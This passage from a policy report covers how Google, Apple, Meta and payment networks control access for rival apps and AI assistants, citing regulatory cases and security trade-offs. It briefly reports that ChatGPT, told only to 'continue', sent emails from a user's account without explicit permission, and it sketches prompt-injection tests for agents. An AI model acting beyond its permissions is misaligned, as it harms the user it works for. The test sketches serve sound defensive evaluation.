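One dispute concerns ambient data. Google may require certification before an assistant searches Ana's stored app data, but not before it listens through her microphone or watches her screen. Kleidermacher and Liderman object that any unvetted app could then get continuous, hidden access, which is what makers of malicious software want. "Hidden" is an overstatement, because the Commission requires the same user consent and awareness as for Google's own services. But Bologa points out that a user can understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation and still not know whether its maker can keep the recording safe. The Commission rejected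 Google's request to restrict these features, reasoning that rivals need the access Google's services have, though Google may ask again. Equal access is a good argument against banning rivals but a poor one against certification, because Google's own services would have to be certified too.

Another objection is to the opt-out, which Kleidermacher and Liderman call "a gift to scammers". A fraudster on the telephone could talk a frightened person through the steps and gain control of every app on the phone. This is a serious risk, since scammers already persuade people to override warnings. But without the opt-out, Google or a certifier it approved could keep an assistant's best features from users who had good reasons to want them. One compromise would be to wait a day before an opt-out takes effect, which would hinder a scammer much more than a user who has made a considered choice. Bologa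 wants independent experts to test whether the existing safeguards can withstand this kind of abuse.

Google and its critics also describe the outside certifiers differently. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that these bodies could admit assistants without oversight by Google or the phone manufacturers, and want Google to keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation. Wolters Kluwer reads the measures as letting Google approve the certifiers and revoke certifications. Both descriptions may be partly right if Google chooses the certifiers but does not review each decision before it takes effect.

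Google has a strong claim to the power to suspend access in an emergency. It can see attacks across many phones, and the Drift theft showed how much damage can occur before anyone revokes access. Letting Google suspend access quickly but temporarily, with a prompt review by someone it did not choose, would protect users without leaving the decision to Google alone.

Google also has a point about the lack of established tests. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that a European baseline standard for securing AI systems appeared only in December 2025 and doesn't yet cover threats specific to agents. Without an agreed test, a four-week assessment may produce a certificate that means little. An assistant can also change after it passes, when its developer replaces the underlying model. Still, no developer, including Google, can promise immunity to prompt injection, so "adequately hardened" has to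 mean some tolerable rate of failure. A competitor should not choose that rate for others without also publishing its own results.

Bologa's most useful proposal is to scrutinize the incumbent as closely as its rivals. George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, has argued that incumbents profit from portraying openness as dangerous. Bologa agrees that regulators should be suspicious, but adds that a self-interested company can still be right about a risk. Testing the safeguards on both sides would show whether it is. For example, a rival assistant asked to rearrange a meeting should be tested with a malicious invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service, and a calendar permission that the user has withdrawn. Google's assistant should face the same tests wherever it has comparable abilities.

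Rivals also have reason to worry about such tests. Bologa cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT, told only to "continue", sent emails from the researcher's account without explicit permission. The Commission will have some evidence of its own when it reads Google's draft conditions, because its AI Office has asked more than 30 AI companies for information, partly on safety and security.

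Kleidermacher and Liderman also see a conflict between the DMA, which opens powerful features to outsiders, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires products to be secure by design. Bologa replies that the DMA requires gatekeepers to comply with privacy and cybersecurity law when they open their systems. Data protection law also applies directly to any rival that handles Ana's messages. This settles which laws apply, but the certification conditions will mostly have to determine how much access is safe.

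Google has appealed to the EU General Court against the Android decision and a parallel order to share search data, arguing that they would weaken privacy and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It also maintains that Android is already open to other services, Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported. Despite the appeals, Google's draft conditions for entry to the scheme are still due on 1 February.

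### Apple and the missing Siri

Article 6(7) binds Apple too, so any rule for Android could become a model for the iPhone. That gave Apple a reason to oppose the draft measures, even though they would burden a competitor. In its response to the consultation in May, Apple (2026) argued that the measures would create unjustifiable privacy and security risks. It listed accidental audio recording, access to data, control over apps and conflicts with EU cybersecurity rules.

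On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it was delaying Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and it blamed the DMA. Apple often argues that opening its system to other companies would harm users' privacy and security. According to Scott Morton, the Commission's position is that Apple may offer Siri AI in the EU if it lets rival assistants interoperate with iOS. On that account, the DMA does not prohibit Siri AI, and Apple withheld it because it would not accept the condition.

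Scott Morton thinks Apple's privacy argument fails. Users are asking for an assistant that can read their email and check their bank balance. Siri AI already relies on Google's Gemini models, for which Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year, so Apple has in effect let in another company. Apple could also set standards for outside developers.

The point about Gemini is weaker than it looks, because Apple says that it runs the model itself and discards personal data afterwards, which is different from giving a Google app free access to the phone. A user's wish for a capable assistant doesn't make every assistant safe either. Setting standards is the better answer, because it meets Apple's concern without keeping every rival out. Apple can reasonably ask for a certification scheme, but its security argument does not justify refusing interoperability altogether.

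Scott Morton also wants a separate investigation of the agreement between Apple and Google. If the built-in assistants on iPhones and Android phones both run on Gemini, and outside assistants cannot compete properly on either, Google could gain control of the market through its rival's phones as well as its own. The Android decision cannot prevent that. Few details of the agreement are public, so this is a reason to investigate, not yet a finding against either company.

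Scott Morton also predicts that guaranteed access will draw AI entrepreneurs to Europe. This is less convincing, because the access depends on where the users are. A developer in California could serve Android users in the EU on the same terms as one in Paris. Each would still have to decide whether it is worth building features that work fully on Android in Europe but perhaps not on iPhones or in the United States.

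Apple's delay shows a limit of Article 6(7). The duty covers only features that the gatekeeper's own products use, so a company can avoid sharing a new feature by not launching it in the EU. European iPhone users then get neither Siri AI nor a rival with the same abilities. Scott Morton expects Apple to lose customers if Android phones offer a choice of capable assistants, but Google does not have to open most of the features until August 2027, so Apple is under little pressure yet.

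## App stores and WhatsApp, where the gatekeeper also competes

Since opening their app stores in 2008, Apple and Google have decided whose software may run on other people's phones. Both also sell apps and services that compete with the ones they admit. Meta has had the same conflict of interest since 2025, when it added its own AI assistant to WhatsApp, which rival assistants were already using.

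### How an app gets onto an iPhone

In most countries, the App Store is the only ordinary way to install an app on an iPhone. It works like this:

1. The developer enrols with Apple, proves its identity and accepts Apple's contract. Apple issues a certificate that ties the developer's name to a cryptographic key.
2. The developer signs the finished app with that key. This is called code signing, and it lets a device detect whether anyone has altered the app since.
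3. Apple reviews the app. Automated tools scan it for malware, and then a person tries it out and compares it with Apple's guidelines.
4. If the app passes, Apple adds its own signature and lists it in the store. An iPhone refuses to run software without a signature that Apple recognises.
5. The app runs in a sandbox. If it wants to use the camera or read Ana's contacts, the phone asks her and enforces her answer.
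6. If Apple later finds that an app is harmful, it can remove it from the store. It can also revoke a developer's certificate, so that software relying on that certificate stops opening.

Google Play works similarly, but Android also lets people install apps from elsewhere after a warning.

Each of these controls has a security purpose, and Apple has used each to enforce or favour its commercial interests as well.

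| Control | Security purpose | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Establishes who is responsible for an app | Developers must accept Apple's commission |
| Review | Finds malware, fraud and misuse of data | Apple rejects apps that avoid its payment system |
| Permissions | Stop an app from taking data without consent | Rivals' advertising has faced more consent prompts than Apple's |
| Removal | Gets rid of apps that turn out to be harmful | Apple removes apps that break its payment rules |

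Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, tested the last of these in August 2020. It had submitted a version of the game with a hidden payment option, which it switched on after Apple's review. Players could then buy the game's currency more cheaply, and Apple received nothing from those purchases. Apple removed Fortnite the same day, and Epic sued.

Apple had a security argument, because a developer that can switch on a hidden payment page after review could also switch on something that steals passwords. But Epic's hidden feature did players no harm, and Apple would have rejected it if Epic had declared it. Apple also threatened to close the account behind Unreal Engine, Epic's software for building games, which many other developers rely on, but a judge stopped Apple from doing so.

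### What review catches and what it misses

Most figures on the safety of app stores come from the companies that run them. Apple reported that it reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected over 1.9 million. The rejections include apps that crashed, copied other apps or mishandled data, so the total is a poor measure of how much malware Apple stopped, and it does not show how much got through. Google said in August 2025 that it had found over 50 times more malware from apps downloaded from the internet than from apps on Google Play. It gave this ratio without the underlying counts when it announced new restrictions on such downloads.

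Independent evidence suggests a gap in the same direction, but a smaller one. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) studied 12 million Android devices running NortonLifeLock security software. Google Play supplied 87% of all app installs and 67% of the unwanted ones. Other app stores supplied 5.7% of installs but over 10% of the unwanted ones, so an app from one of them was more than twice as likely to be unwanted as an app from Google Play. Direct downloads from the web were rare but even more likely to be unwanted.

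"Unwanted" covers aggressive advertising software as well as malware, which may partly explain why the gap is so much smaller than Google's. People who look for pirated apps may also avoid Google Play, which would make other sources look worse regardless of what Google's reviewers did. Even so, this is decent evidence that a well-run central store lowers the risk.

Nobody can make the same comparison for iPhones, because so few people have been able to install apps from outside the App Store. At the trial of Epic's case in 2021, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, pointed instead to the Mac, which allows apps from anywhere, and said it had an unacceptable amount of malware. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave this testimony little weight. Federighi had said earlier that he had no data comparing the two systems, and Apple had tools for collecting malware data on the Mac but not on the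 iPhone. She still accepted that security was a genuine reason for Apple's restrictions, and she thought human review was useful against scams that software cannot recognise.

Malware has passed app review on a large scale. In 2015, attackers circulated a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and honest developers unknowingly used it to build infected apps. Every app carried its real developer's valid signature. The attack affected about 2,500 apps and 128 million users, according to Apple emails that emerged in Epic's case. In 2025, the security company Kaspersky found malware in both Apple's and Google's stores that searched people's photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. It requested access to photos when the user opened a support chat, where the request looked normal, so users lost data even though the permission system worked as designed.

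Review also misses apps that contain no malware but cheat their users. In 2021, *The Washington Post* examined the App Store's 1,000 highest-grossing apps and judged nearly 2% of them to be scams. Those apps had taken an estimated $48 million, and Apple earned commission on the sales. A platform that takes a share of revenue may therefore be too lenient with profitable fraud as well as too strict with competitors.

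### Commissions and the long case of *Epic v. Apple*

Apple's standard commission on digital goods sold in apps is 30%. It falls to 15% for developers that earn less than $1 million a year, and for subscriptions after the first year. For a long time Apple also banned "steering", or telling users inside an app that they can pay less elsewhere. A music service that competed with Apple Music could therefore owe Apple 30% of a new subscription and be barred from telling users in its app that the subscription was cheaper on its website.

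Epic lost most of its case against Apple in September 2021. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not find that Apple had an illegal monopoly, but she ruled that its ban on developers steering users to other ways to pay broke California's unfair competition law, and she ordered Apple to allow links to them. She also accepted an estimate by Epic's expert, which Apple disputed, that the App Store's operating margin exceeded 75%. A margin that high makes it hard to explain the commission as the cost of keeping users safe.

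The order took effect in January 2024, after the appeals. Apple permitted the links but charged a 27% commission, or 12% for some developers, on purchases made through them. On a $10 purchase, a developer would owe Apple $2.70 and pay roughly 30 cents for card processing, about the same in total as the $3 Apple charged for a sale inside the app. Apple also added friction, such as warning screens and extra clicks (Park, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal in Epic App Store Case*).

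In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases. Her ruling relied heavily on internal documents, which showed that Apple's staff had worked out that the links would save developers little or nothing and had discussed how to make the warning sound more frightening. Without those documents, an outsider could have mistaken the warning screen for ordinary consumer protection.

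The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but thought a permanent ban on any commission went too far. Apple appealed to the Supreme Court, which agreed on 30 June 2026 to hear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). In August Apple proposed a 15% commission (Law360, *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*). Epic filed its main brief on 13 November, and the justices will hear arguments on 11 January 2027. Links in American apps remain free of commission for now, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

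Apple has asked the Supreme Court whether a court can hold it in contempt for charging a commission that the original order did not mention, and whether Epic, which never brought a class action, can win an order that protects every developer. Tsai (2026) collects press reports on both questions in *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling*. Apple argues that a court should not punish it for violating an injunction's "spirit", according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*.

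Apple has a point about fair warning, since a company should be able to tell from an order what it forbids. But if Apple wins on that ground, other gatekeepers will learn that they can respond to an order to open up by charging a fee that makes opening up worthless. Judges would then have to anticipate every such fee. Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft want the Supreme Court to uphold the contempt ruling (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

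### Whether Apple favours its own apps

Outsiders can measure some kinds of self-preferencing without seeing internal documents. In 2019 *The New York Times* analysed six years of App Store search rankings and found that Apple's own apps had recently come first for at least 700 search terms. Apple had changed its search algorithm that July, and its apps then dropped in the results for many popular terms. Their popularity had not changed suddenly, so the algorithm must have accounted for part of their lead. Popularity could also explain some of it, since many people look for Apple's apps.

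Privacy rules are harder to judge. Since 2021 Apple has required apps to show a prompt before they track users across other companies' apps and websites. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over this system in March 2025 because other companies' apps had to ask users twice to obtain valid consent for advertising, while Apple asked only once for its own. The authority did not object to the aim of protecting privacy. The prompt gave users real control over their data, but the way Apple applied it also gave Apple an advantage. An outside authority could object to the unequal treatment without deciding whether privacy or competitive advantage was the stronger motive.

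### Notarization, a malware check on its own

Notarization is meant to separate the malware check from Apple's other rules. Apple introduced it on the Mac, where developers can distribute apps from their own websites. The developer uploads a signed app, and Apple's servers scan it and issue an electronic ticket if they find no malware. When Ana first opens the app, her Mac checks for the ticket and blocks the app if there isn't one. Apple does not judge the app's content or business model, and it takes no share of the sales.

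An automatic scan is a fairly weak defence. In August 2020 the security researchers Peter Dantini and Patrick Wardle found that Apple had notarized Shlayer, a common program that installs unwanted advertising software. Apple revoked the certificates, but within days the attackers were distributing newly notarized copies.

Apple brought notarization to the iPhone in March 2024, when the Digital Markets Act obliged it to let people in the EU install apps from other stores. The iPhone version adds human reviewers, who apply a shorter list of rules than the App Store's. Separating notarization from App Store review works to some extent. In February 2025 Apple notarized Hot Tub, a pornography app that it would not have allowed in its own store, and complained publicly about having to do so.

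Developers say Apple still uses the narrower check for other purposes. In July 2024 Epic complained that Apple had twice refused to notarize its game store because the install button and a label looked too much like Apple's. Apple soon approved the store but told Epic to change the design later. That dispute was about confusing users, or perhaps about protecting Apple's design, not malware. In 2025 Apple cut off iTorrent, a file-sharing app available through another store, and later cited rules on government sanctions.

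Apple also charged developers who accepted the new terms. They initially owed €0.50 a year for each install above one million, even if the app was free. Apple has since revised its EU fees, but the original charge could have deterred a popular free app from leaving the App Store, however safe the app was. A separate malware check therefore helps competitors little if the company that runs it also sets the fees and handles complaints.

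A platform would learn even less from notarizing an AI agent. The scan covers the app on the phone, but the model usually runs on the developer's servers, and clean code does not protect an agent against prompt injection. An effective check would have to test the agent's behaviour.

### WhatsApp before and after October 2025

WhatsApp controls companies' access to its messaging service through the WhatsApp for Business API, which connects their own systems to it. An airline can use the API to answer a passenger's question. AI companies used it to offer assistants that people could message like any other contact. One of these, Poke, connects to a user's email, calendar and files, so Ana could have asked it on WhatsApp to move her Thursday meeting.

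Meta at first invited developers to build AI chatbots for WhatsApp, according to Meta material quoted in the Italian Competition Authority's decision (2025). Luzia, an assistant from the Spanish company Factoria Elcano, launched there in April 2023. Elcano told the authority that it initially paid Meta about $5,000 a month, and that its payments had passed $1 million just over a year later. Meta stopped charging for messages like Luzia's in November 2024, and ChatGPT launched on WhatsApp the following month.

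In March 2025 Meta built its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. Meta gave it an icon on the main screen and a place in the search bar, and rivals couldn't get either. The Italian authority began investigating this arrangement in July.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the API's terms to ban "AI Providers" from using the API when an AI product was the main thing on offer, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". The ban applied to newcomers at once, while assistants already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders, but general-purpose assistants other than Meta AI had to leave.

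### The reasons Meta gave

According to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*, Meta said it had built the API for customer support and updates, and that general-purpose chatbots generated too many messages and needed a different kind of support. *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025) quotes a spokesperson telling Reuters that chatbots had "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support".

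This claim was about capacity rather than security, and it is plausible. People chat with an assistant far more than with an airline, and Meta was carrying those messages for free. But Meta's rule would exclude an assistant with a hundred users and admit a retailer that sent millions of messages, so it did not target heavy use. Limiting each account's traffic, or charging enough to cover its cost, would have dealt with the strain directly.

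Rivals also proposed milder solutions. OpenAI told the Italian authority that it had offered to contribute money and staff to running the infrastructure. Elcano had asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message. Both said their proposals had led to nothing. Elcano added that it saw no intrinsic difference between chatbot conversations and others on WhatsApp.

Meta also argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, since Gemini, Grok and Claude had all found users without ever being on it. This is good evidence that a large company can do without WhatsApp, but weaker evidence that a startup whose product runs inside messaging apps can. Meta told investors in April 2025 that people used Meta AI more on WhatsApp than on any of its other apps, which also counts against its argument.

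### Two regulators and a price

The Italian Competition Authority acted first, ordering Meta on 24 December 2025 to suspend the new terms in Italy while its investigation continued (*A576*, 2025). The European Commission had opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it might also impose a temporary order.

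Meta responded by charging assistants in Italy from 16 February, and in March it readmitted them across the rest of the EEA for a fee. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* reports fees of €0.0490 to €0.1323 a message, depending on the country. If Ana received ten replies a day, her assistant's maker would owe Meta about €15 to €40 a month for her alone. Few companies could afford that for a free service. The maker would also pay three times for an answer split into three messages.

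On 15 April the Commission told Meta that the fee looked equivalent to the ban and extended its case to Italy, as reported in PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). Meta then offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, and stopped charging on 13 May.

On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access to WhatsApp, within five working days. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), WhatsApp appeared to be dominant among messaging apps in the EEA, and Meta appeared to have abused that position by closing an interface it had developed for others and previously opened to them. The order lasts until the Commission decides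 the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It appealed to the EU General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. In October the Commission published its full decision, in which it had rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fees restored meaningful access (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

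The order remains in force, but Meta's terms still admit rival assistants only where the law requires it, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). Access is free in the EEA and, since 15 October, in Türkiye, but assistants must pay in Brazil. Meta does not list Britain or the United States, so Poke could answer Ana on WhatsApp in Dublin but not in London.

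Meta's complaint about subsidy has become stronger since June. On 1 October it began charging ordinary businesses for replies to their customers, so in the EEA a bakery now pays for messages that OpenAI can send for free. The Commission froze the old price because doing so was quick and left no room for argument. A fairer permanent rule might let Meta charge assistants what it charges everyone else, provided the price reflects the cost of carrying the message. Such a rule would be harder to supervise, because Meta controls the cost figures. The rule would also need to account for Meta AI, which pays no outside company for its place in WhatsApp.

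A similar question is arising over the AI that businesses use for customer service. A business that uses Meta's own AI agent pays a single charge, based on the amount of text processed. A business that uses another company's agent pays that company and also pays Meta to deliver each message (Outlook Business, *WhatsApp is launching a new pricing structure later this year*, 2026). The two charges together may not exceed Meta's single charge, so a finding of self-preferencing would depend on the actual rates.

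### Whether the order will survive

The Commission has so far had to establish only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of irreparable harm. It rarely acts on that basis. The order against Meta is only the second of its kind under the current rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The Commission had earlier imposed measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, but a court suspended them within months and the Commission eventually withdrew them, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*.

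Lawyers disagree about what the Commission must ultimately prove. Steptoe thinks the decisive questions will be whether the API is indispensable to competing assistants and whether closing it eliminates effective competition. That would be difficult to show, given how well ChatGPT does on its own. In the competition-law blog post *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, escadas offers a reading more favourable to the Commission. It relies on the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Under that ruling, a dominant company that built a platform for others to use can break the law by refusing a rival access, even if the rival could survive without it. The Commission closely follows this reasoning when it describes the API as developed for third parties.

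The Android Auto ruling also lets a company refuse access if granting it would be technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. A platform that wants to exclude an agent therefore has an incentive to call its objection a security problem, and the regulator needs a way to check that claim.

### Evidence that separates security from exclusion

Apple's and Meta's rules suggest several things an outsider should ask for. The easiest to obtain is the rule itself, which can be compared with its stated purpose. Meta's ban depended on what a company sold, although the harm Meta described depended on how many messages the company sent. Apple's 27% commission applied to purchases on a developer's own website, where Apple's review did nothing to protect the buyer. A poor match doesn't prove bad intent, but it shifts the burden onto the gatekeeper to explain why a narrower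 rule would not have worked.

Other evidence would have to come from the gatekeeper. For an app store, an outsider would want malware rates for each way software reaches a phone, and a record of refusals that separates security failures from breaches of payment rules. The record should also show whether apps that compete with the operator's own wait longer or are refused more often. For WhatsApp, the equivalent would be traffic and costs by type of customer, including Meta AI. An app developer cannot demand any of this, and Federighi's testimony showed that the gatekeeper may never have collected it.

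The most revealing evidence against Apple came from its internal documents, which became public only because a court could compel Apple to produce them. Epic could afford the years of litigation this took, but most developers could realistically get such evidence only through a regulator with the power to demand it.

### How long correction took

| | Apple's ban on steering | Meta's ban on rival assistants |
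|---|---|---|
| Start | Epic sues in August 2020 | New terms in October 2025 |
| First order to open access | September 2021 | December 2025 in Italy, June 2026 for the whole EEA |
| Fee that undermined access | January 2024 | February 2026 in Italy, March 2026 elsewhere in the EEA |
| Access without the fee | April 2025 | May 2026 |
| Still undecided | Supreme Court appeal | Commission's investigation and Meta's appeal |

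Epic waited four years and eight months for links that cost developers nothing, while Meta's rivals waited seven months. The WhatsApp case was simpler because Meta only had to return to terms it had recently offered (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The difference also reflects who was hurt by delay. Apple kept its steering rule through most of its appeals, so it made money from every month of litigation. The Commission's order binds Meta while the dispute continues, so Meta has reason to want a quick decision.

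A temporary order could also harm Meta unfairly. If the General Court finds that Meta did nothing wrong, Meta will have carried its competitors' messages for free with no obvious way to recover the cost. That loss would be small and measurable for a company of Meta's size, while the loss to an excluded startup could be much harder to reverse. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024, its monthly users fell by 50 to 60%. OpenAI likewise told the Italian authority that only a tiny share of ChatGPT's weekly users on WhatsApp had switched to its app when it encouraged them to. Both companies wanted the authority to intervene, but Elcano's figure describes a drop that happened before the dispute began.

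## Payment networks and the rules for letting agents spend

Apple and Meta usually lose little when fraud gets past their rules. Like them, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard control a system that other businesses can hardly do without, but the networks' rules specify which company pays for each kind of fraud. This gives banks and shops a financial reason to prevent fraud. The networks are now extending the system to purchases by AI agents.

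### How a card payment works

Suppose Ana buys a pair of trainers online for $199 with a Visa credit card. Her bank, the issuer, gave her the card. The shop has a contract with an acquirer, a bank or payment company that handles card payments for it. Visa connects the two, but it doesn't lend Ana money or hold the shop's account.

1. Ana enters her card details, and the shop sends them to its acquirer.
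2. The acquirer asks Ana's bank, over Visa's network, to approve the payment.
3. Her bank checks the card, her credit limit and any signs of fraud, and approves or declines within seconds.
4. Once the shop has shipped the trainers, the acquirer submits the payment. Visa works out what the banks owe each other, and Ana's bank sends the money, minus its fee.
5. The acquirer takes its own fee and Visa's, and pays the rest to the shop.

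At rates typical of an American online sale, the $199 divides like this:

| Recipient | Rate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's bank | 1.8% plus 10 cents, called interchange | $3.68 |
| Visa | 0.14% | $0.28 |
| The acquirer | 0.3% plus 10 cents | $0.70 |
| The shop | The remainder | $194.34 |

Visa gets the smallest share, but it sets the rate for interchange, the largest fee. Banks receive interchange and choose which network's cards to issue, so a network has a reason to keep the rate high. The shop pays the fee but doesn't help set the rate.

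Three weeks later, Ana tells her bank that she never bought any trainers. American law limits her liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and Visa's rules normally reduce it to nothing. Her bank refunds her and issues a chargeback, which recovers the $199 from the acquirer, and the acquirer takes it from the shop. The shop has lost the trainers and the payment, and it typically owes a dispute fee of about $15.

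If the shop used 3-D Secure, the loss from fraud usually falls on Ana's bank instead. With 3-D Secure, the buyer's bank checks the buyer's identity during the purchase, for example through its app. If the shop contests a chargeback and the banks cannot agree, Visa decides the case.

Visa writes the rules and hears appeals, while acquirers admit shops and issuers approve each payment. Visa's network divides the five jobs among more companies than Apple's App Store does.

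### Certificates, tokens and what the networks gain from them

In 2006, Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a council to maintain the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers areas such as encryption, access to systems and security testing. The card networks, not the council, enforce the standard through acquirers, which can fine a merchant or stop serving it. Large merchants need a formal assessment every year, while small ones can usually fill in a questionnaire instead.

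Passing the assessment doesn't guarantee security. The American retailer Target passed in September 2013, and about two months later attackers began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from it.

Tokenization protects card numbers by replacing them with payment tokens, which are substitute numbers that each work only in a particular setting, such as on one phone or at one shop. The payment network keeps the record that links each token to the real card. A thief who copies a token usually cannot spend with it elsewhere. The ordinary OAuth access tokens that attackers took from Drift lacked this restriction.

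Keeping that record also gives a network power over its competitors. American law requires debit cards to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, so that shops can choose the cheaper one. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, found that Mastercard was refusing to convert tokens back to card numbers when rival networks needed them for online payments from digital wallets. This forced shops to use Mastercard for those payments, and the Commission ordered it to stop refusing. The case matters for agents because they buy online and most of the new schemes rely on tokens.

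### From bank ownership to the stock market

Banks used to own both Visa and Mastercard. Visa grew out of a card programme that Bank of America started in 1958, and its member banks later ran it jointly. The banks used their control against competitors by barring network members from issuing American Express or Discover cards. The Justice Department won a case against this rule in 2001.

Merchants also argued that competing banks were fixing prices when they set interchange through a network they owned. Mastercard went public in 2006 and Visa in 2008, partly to reduce this legal risk. Ownership passed to investors, but banks still received interchange and merchants still objected to it.

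That dispute is now two decades old. In June 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a revised settlement worth $38 billion (BNN Bloomberg, *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge's approval*, 2026). The settlement would cut interchange by a tenth of a percentage point for five years, or 20 cents on Ana's trainers, and let shops refuse some categories of card. *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants* (Adams, 2026) reported that retail lobbyists objected within hours and analysts predicted an appeal. In October, *Visa, Mastercard, Major Banks Facing New Litigation Over 'Anticompetitive' Merchant Credit Card* (Rizzi, 2026) described another class action, which accuses the networks and some large banks of conspiring to inflate the fees.

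The Justice Department sued Visa again in September 2024, this time over debit cards. It alleges that Visa handles more than 60% of American debit payments and illegally protects that position, partly through contracts that charge merchants and their acquirers much more if they send too many payments through other networks.

A simplified example with invented prices shows why this could work. A shop takes a million debit payments a year. Visa is the only network that can handle 400,000 of them, but a rival could handle the other 600,000. Visa charges 10 cents a payment, or 6 cents if the shop sends it everything. The rival charges 4 cents. If the shop uses the rival where it can, it pays Visa $40,000 and the rival $24,000, a total of $64,000. If it sends everything to Visa, it pays $60,000. The rival loses the business even though its price is a third lower than Visa's discounted price.

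The second allegation is that Visa paid technology companies, including Apple, not to build competing payment systems. Visa denies breaking the law. Judge John Koeltl refused to dismiss the case in June 2025. A year later, Law360's *Visa Beats Securities Class Action, For Good* reported that investors had lost a related case and still described Visa's debit practices as the subject of the Department's lawsuit.

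If the Department is right, AI companies are an obvious place to look for similar deals, because an assistant that shops for a large part of the population could steer payments to a cheaper network, as Apple could have done.

### UPI and Pix, where the state is closer to the operator

India and Brazil built payment systems that move money directly between bank accounts. Both cost shops much less than credit cards, but they divide the jobs differently.

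The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company owned by banks and supervised by the central bank, runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). To pay with UPI, a shopper scans a code with an app such as PhonePe or Google Pay and enters a PIN. NPCI's system then tells the shopper's bank to take the money out and the shop's bank to add it. Since 2020 shops have paid no fee for ordinary payments from a bank account, and the government subsidises some of the cost. UPI handled more than 20 billion payments in August 2025.

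NPCI also decides which apps may join and on what terms. WhatsApp could offer UPI payments to only a limited number of its users until the end of 2024, when NPCI removed the last limit. NPCI has found it harder to restrain apps that are already large. PhonePe and Google Pay carry most UPI payments, and in 2020 NPCI said no app should carry more than 30%. It has repeatedly postponed this cap, most recently in December 2024, to the end of 2026. Enforcing the cap would mean turning away customers who chose those apps.

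NPCI has conflicts of interest too. It is owned by banks, which compete with the non-bank apps for customers, and its subsidiary runs BHIM, another UPI app. But the central bank can overrule NPCI and does not earn money from either.

The Central Bank of Brazil both wrote the rules for Pix, which it launched in November 2020, and runs the system that moves the money. It required every institution with more than 500,000 customer accounts to participate. Large banks therefore couldn't stay out of Pix to protect their card business, which probably helped it spread quickly. Individuals pay nothing to use Pix, and shops pay a small fraction of what a credit card costs them.

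A regulator that operates a payment system has to judge its own competitors. In June 2020 WhatsApp launched payments in Brazil using Visa and Mastercard. About a week later, the central bank ordered the two networks to suspend the service, saying it needed to assess the risks to competition and to the payment system. The central bank launched its own system, Pix, that November and approved WhatsApp's service the following March. Its stated reasons were plausible, since WhatsApp was on nearly every Brazilian phone and could have taken over the market quickly. But the central bank was also preparing to launch Pix, and an outsider could not easily tell how much that influenced its decision. In 2025 the US government opened a trade investigation, partly into whether Brazil favours its own payment system over American ones.

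The same conflict affects security. An employee of C&M Software, a company that connects smaller banks to Pix, sold credentials to attackers, who used them in mid-2025 to take at least 541 million reais from one institution's reserves. The central bank quickly cut off parts of C&M's service and later tightened its rules for such companies. But it had also authorised the connection, and no separate regulator was responsible for checking whether the central bank's own supervision had failed.

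Neither UPI nor Pix has a settled way of admitting agents. In October 2025, NPCI, the payment company Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot in which people could shop in ChatGPT and pay through UPI. Google's protocol for agent payments lists both systems as future additions.

### One purchase with a signed mandate

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. It uses a mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

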